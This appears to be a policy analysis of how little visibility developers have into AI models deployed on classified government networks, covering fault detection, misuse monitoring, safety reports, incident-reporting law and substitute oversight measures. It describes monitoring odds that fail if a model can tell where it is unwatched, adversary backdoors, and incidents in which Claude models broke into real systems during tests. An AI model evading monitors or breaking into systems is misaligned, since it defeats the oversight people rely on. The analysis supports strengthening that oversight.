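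Anthropic's tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The company's privacy controls also kept engineers from freely reading the conversations where answers had gone wrong. So the diagnosis was slow even though Anthropic ran the service, had a record of its changes and could read the examples that users chose to send.

On a classified network, Anthropic would have had much less evidence. The cloud operator would have the server logs and the list of recent changes, and users' examples might be classified. Engineers would be unable to compare symptoms across three kinds of processor if the region had only one.

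Faults are also harder to detect when a system has fewer users. Suppose a public service normally gets 1,000 complaints a day and a new fault adds 80. If complaints arrive independently, the daily total typically varies by about 32 either way, so 80 more would stand out on the first day. A classified network with 1% of the traffic would normally get ten complaints a day, and the same fault would add less than one. It would take about 100 days to collect equally strong evidence.

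All three bugs came in with changes Anthropic made to a busy service. A classified network has one advantage here, because an operator that changes its serving software once a month introduces fewer bugs and has fewer recent changes to check when answers get worse.

Even with better tests, developers still need user complaints. Fortune (2026) reported that in April 2026 Anthropic acknowledged another quality problem, this time in its programming tool Claude Code, after some users had cancelled their subscriptions. Analysts on a classified network can't cancel in the same way or compare experiences with strangers on social media.

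### A surveillance platform found by monitoring

In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account that was using Claude to build a commercial surveillance platform aimed at Iran and the Gulf, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). Anthropic caught the project before the platform was operating. This is one of many cases in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic also found cyberattacks, influence campaigns and weapons work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

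Projects like this can be hard to spot from a single prompt. Requests to match names across two lists or fix a database look like ordinary office work. The purpose may become clear only when someone reads a few hundred requests from the same account together. A monitor that scores each prompt separately, as Claude Gov's appears to, could miss such a project even if someone read all the scores.

Some of what Anthropic bans on its public service is routine for an intelligence agency. Axios reported that Chinese officials used Claude to analyse social media posts and choose people to watch or question. A US agency might lawfully do similar analysis on foreign targets, and Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon allowed some of this analysis. To tell a permitted project from a forbidden one, a reviewer would need to know who the targets were and what legal authority the agency had, and Anthropic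 would not have learned either from the prompts alone.

An agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog, can demand both. For this kind of misuse, an inspector with complete logs would be more useful than a developer with the prompts. But inspectors usually examine a sample of past work, and they would be unlikely to stop a project within days, which a developer can do by closing an account.

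### What safety reports assume

Developers publish safety reports to explain why they consider their models safe enough to use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, includes a short assessment of Claude Gov. The main Claude Gov model at the time was a variant of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic had trained lightly to refuse less in classified work. Sonnet 4.5 was released on 29 September 2025, so the model's version age was more than four months when the report came out. Its release lag is unknown because the date it reached a classified network is not public.

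Anthropic tested the variant with automated conversations and called the assessment "lightweight". It relied on its fuller tests of the commercial Sonnet 4.5 for most other evidence. The variant was much more willing than the commercial model to help with tasks that would normally count as misuse, and in some cases more willing than Anthropic had intended. Anthropic found little or no change in deception or sabotage and saw no reason for specific concern about sabotage.

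This is less testing than the company's earlier promise suggested. In June 2025, Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* said that the first Claude Gov models had gone through the same rigorous safety testing as the company's other models. It is reasonable to test a slightly changed model less, but a developer would want to monitor a change like the unintended willingness to help once the model is in real use.

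Anthropic says its "limited visibility into government use" makes realistic testing harder, so it is less confident of catching a backdoor planted by an adversary. It considers monitoring within governments only a weak protection, though it expects government staff to have a fairly good chance of noticing a model that took steps towards a catastrophe.

The February report also assumes that no major government relies so heavily on Claude that the model could strongly influence high-stakes decisions. Yet on 26 February, Anthropic announced that the Pentagon and other security agencies used Claude extensively for work such as intelligence analysis and operational planning. Both statements could be true, since analysts can use a tool heavily without it strongly influencing their conclusions. But Anthropic can't check this, so if its assumption were wrong, it would have to find out from officials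 or the press.

Anthropic's strongest commercial models have classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons. The company doesn't require them for Claude Gov on Amazon's secret and top secret clouds, where it relies on the government's vetting of users and the security of the buildings where they work. That is a sensible tradeoff for many users, but millions of people hold clearances, and the vetting for a clearance doesn't determine who should get help with biology.

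Anthropic's next risk report, published in August, raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The report's main argument covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) explains that one of the argument's eight routes to disaster is a model undermining decisions in a major government.

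Part of the argument is that a misaligned model would probably try something harmful more than once, and that Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use would catch at least one attempt. If the model makes k attempts, a share m of them happens where someone is monitoring, and the monitor catches a share d of those, then:

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − m × d)^k

If a model makes ten attempts, each with a 50% chance of being monitored and a 50% chance of being caught if monitored, the chance of catching at least one is 94%. Without monitoring, the chance is zero. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which fails if the model can tell where it is not monitored.

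*Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes monitoring that covers most of Anthropic's internal users. Other Claude models read the conversations, and staff then review about 50 of the most worrying cases each week. Anthropic argues that the risk outside the company is lower because customers use its models less, and more cautiously, than its own staff do. That may be right for most customers, but on a classified network it depends on how the agency uses the model and any monitoring the agency does itself.

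Monitoring inside Anthropic has failed too. On 30 July, the company reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). It found them by reviewing stored records of 141,006 test runs. Rep. Casar's office asked whether the company could now confirm that there were no others (*Anthropic follow up letter*, 2026).

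Stored conversations also helped Anthropic investigate a second failure. For eleven months, its blocking classifiers for biological weapons didn't run on about 133 million exchanges by contractors and others who rated its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the safety logs. Anthropic still had the raw conversations, so it had another Claude model read every human message. The model flagged 1,197 conversations. After setting aside those from Anthropic's own teams and from deliberate safety tests, staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

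If someone found a similar gap on a classified network, Anthropic couldn't carry out that review, but the agency could if it had kept the conversations and had a model on the network to read them.

OpenAI and Google appear to have published no comparable assessment of a model on a classified network. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, treats usage monitoring as one of the main protections against malicious users. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also lists monitoring, account moderation and jailbreak detection. OpenAI says it runs its own safeguards under its Pentagon agreement, but without published results, outsiders can't tell whether its general safety claims hold there. Anthropic has disclosed more about the gap than its rivals, which may make its position look worse by comparison than it is.

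### Incident reporting in California and the EU

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. These incidents include death or injury caused by a loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk.

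SB 53's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that sees nothing on a classified network may never have to report anything. The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. A fatal loss of control could still count as an incident, but the developer would need the government's permission to disclose any classified details. Anthropic covers SB 53 compliance in a separate document, so its risk reports don't show how it would handle such a case.

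The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The accompanying code of practice allows two to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm. But the act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and a variant supplied only to US agencies isn't on the EU market.

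The commercial version of the same model remains covered. Suppose a fault causes a serious accident on a US classified network and is also present in the version that European hospitals use. The developer probably wouldn't have to report the US accident. If it knew about the fault, it would still have to address the risk in Europe, but it might not learn of the fault until a hospital had an accident too.

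### The case for and against sharing usage data

The government has good reasons to keep prompts from a developer. An analyst's questions can reveal whom an agency is watching, what it doesn't know and what it plans to do. A company that collected prompts from several agencies would become an attractive target for foreign spies. Even request counts can be sensitive, since a sudden rise in requests to translate one language could point to an operation.

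Officials also worry about control, because a supplier that can see how the military uses its model can more easily object. Some may suspect that a developer would use government data to improve its commercial products, although a contract can forbid this.

Developers need the data to fix faults, test new versions on realistic work and support the safety claims they make to the public. Without it, a company that bans certain uses has no good way to learn whether customers comply. Developers also have a commercial interest in the data, because knowing in detail what an agency needs would help them win its next contract.

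The government has a much stronger case for withholding prompts than for withholding simple measurements of quality. A quarterly figure for the share of requests a model refused would rarely reveal an operation, especially if the agency rounded it and combined data from several networks. Withholding that figure protects little and leaves the developer unsure whether its model works.

### Substitutes for direct visibility

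Company employees with clearances can look at a failed prompt on the network itself, if the agency agrees that they need to see it. OpenAI says cleared engineers will work on its Pentagon deployment. But a clearance alone isn't enough, since Anthropic had a Top Secret facility clearance and still couldn't see the prompts. Cleared staff can't repeat classified details to colleagues outside, so a single engineer may have to diagnose a fault that a whole team would work on in the public service.

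An agency can sanitise a failure report by replacing the secret parts of the prompt with invented ones. If the model drops the word "not" when it translates an intercepted message, someone can write a harmless message in the same dialect and check that the error still occurs. Sometimes it won't, because the error depended on a detail that the writer removed. If each report needs four hours of rewriting and two of security review, 50 reports a month would take 300 hours, or about two full-time staff. An agency could do this for serious faults but probably not for every bad answer.

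**Unclassified test copies.** The developer can run the same weights and serving software on an unclassified network, where its engineers can inspect everything. The copy must closely match the classified installation. In 2025, one of Anthropic's bugs came from the compiler for Google's processors, so the bug would not have appeared in a test copy running on Nvidia processors. The operator would also have to tell the developer about every change it made to the classified installation.

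Government testers with security expertise can find weaknesses that a company misses and explain them to its engineers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how US and British government testers found a jailbreak that led the company to redesign part of its safeguards. Those testers had close access to Anthropic's systems and could discuss what they found, which is harder when the evidence comes from a classified network.

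Testing also misses behaviour that appears only in long, realistic work. Anthropic carried out a 24-hour safety review before giving its staff wide access to an early version of Mythos Preview. The most worrying behaviour emerged only afterwards, in monitored internal use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. An evaluation team would need to keep monitoring the model after installation to catch such behaviour on a classified network.

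**Shared test sets.** The agency and the developer can agree on a set of unclassified questions with known answers. The agency runs the model on them every night on the classified network and sends out only the score. Suppose there are 2,000 questions and the model normally gets about 100 wrong, give or take ten. If every affected answer were wrong, Anthropic's routing bug at its worst would have added about 300 errors, an obvious change. At its original rate of 0.8%, it would have added about 15, which could be chance on a single night but not if it continued for a week.

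A nightly test is the cheapest of these measures and reveals the least information, so every classified deployment should have one. Together with a closely matched test copy, it would probably catch most serious infrastructure bugs. The nightly test can't detect misuse, because its questions come from testers, not users. To detect misuse, the agency has to keep its own logs and authorize someone independent to read them.
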